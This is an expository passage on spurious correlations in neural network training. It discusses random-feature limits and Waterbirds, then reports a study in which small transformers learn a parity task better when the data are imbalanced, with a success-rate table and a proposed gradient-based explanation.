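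Bombari and Mondelli's theorem implies a stricter limit. When the numbers of inputs and examples are comparable, a very wide random-feature model makes almost the same predictions as linear regression on the inputs, whatever rule generated the labels. Even with more features, it therefore cannot learn a core cue based on XOR, because no weighted sum of the inputs can compute XOR.

On Waterbirds this matters less, because the random layer's inputs are pretrained features, and a linear probe can already predict the bird type from features of this kind. The sweep is good evidence about how a classifier weighs cues that are already available, but it provides no evidence about whether a spurious correlation prevents a network from learning the core cue, or whether a larger network would learn it more easily.

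### When balanced data made learning harder

The answer can be quite different when the network has to learn the core cue, as an experiment with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, shows. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained transformers to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers between 0 and 19 was odd or even. The spurious cue, whether the largest number was odd or even, agreed with the label in 50%, 70% or 90% of the 16,384 training examples.

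A run counted as successful if the network at some point classified all 2,048 examples in a separate test set correctly. The cue was wrong in every test example, so a network that relied on it would score near zero. The table gives the share of successful runs out of 30.

| Network | 50% agreement | 70% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
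| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

The two-layer networks did best with the most unbalanced data. The one-layer networks did not benefit from the imbalance, and the single-head network did clearly worse as it grew.

Chou and Hoang propose that the spurious cue helps because the network learns it quickly. Once the network classifies the majority examples correctly and confidently, their loss is close to zero and they hardly affect further training. The minority examples then provide most of the training signal, and a network with enough capacity can learn the real rule from them. In the two-layer, two-head networks at 90% agreement, the gradient from minority examples ended up about 17 times as large as that from majority examples.

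However, a large minority gradient is not enough for a network to learn the rule. In the one-layer, one-head networks it was about nine times as large, and none of them learned the rule. The explanation also rests on correlations, since Chou and Hoang did not change the gradients to see whether the outcome changed.

The failures at 50% agreement differ from those on Waterbirds. At 50% the cue carries no information about the label, and the two-layer, two-head networks never developed a strong response to the largest number. They failed because they did not learn to compute whether the sum was odd or even. When Chou and Hoang made the task easier by using numbers from 0 to 10, the same kind of network succeeded in all ten runs with balanced data.

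In a version with three classes, the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by 3, and the cue was the first number's remainder. The two-layer, two-head network succeeded in 93% of runs when the cue agreed with the label 15% of the time, and in 90% when it agreed 50% of the time. It succeeded in no runs when the cue agreed 33% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance and means the cue carried no information about the label. So an imbalance in either direction helped.

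Depth had a less consistent effect. In the three-class version, when the cue was instead the largest number's remainder, a one-layer network had the highest success rate, 50%, compared with 27% for the best two-layer network. Success could also be temporary. With a stronger weight penalty, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached a perfect score at 90% agreement, but 15 of those 21 later lost it.

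Chou and Hoang argue that balancing the data can therefore be counterproductive, although they did not test subsampling or upweighting. Their results apply to feature learning. DFR balances only the data for the last layer, so it would keep any benefit of the imbalance.
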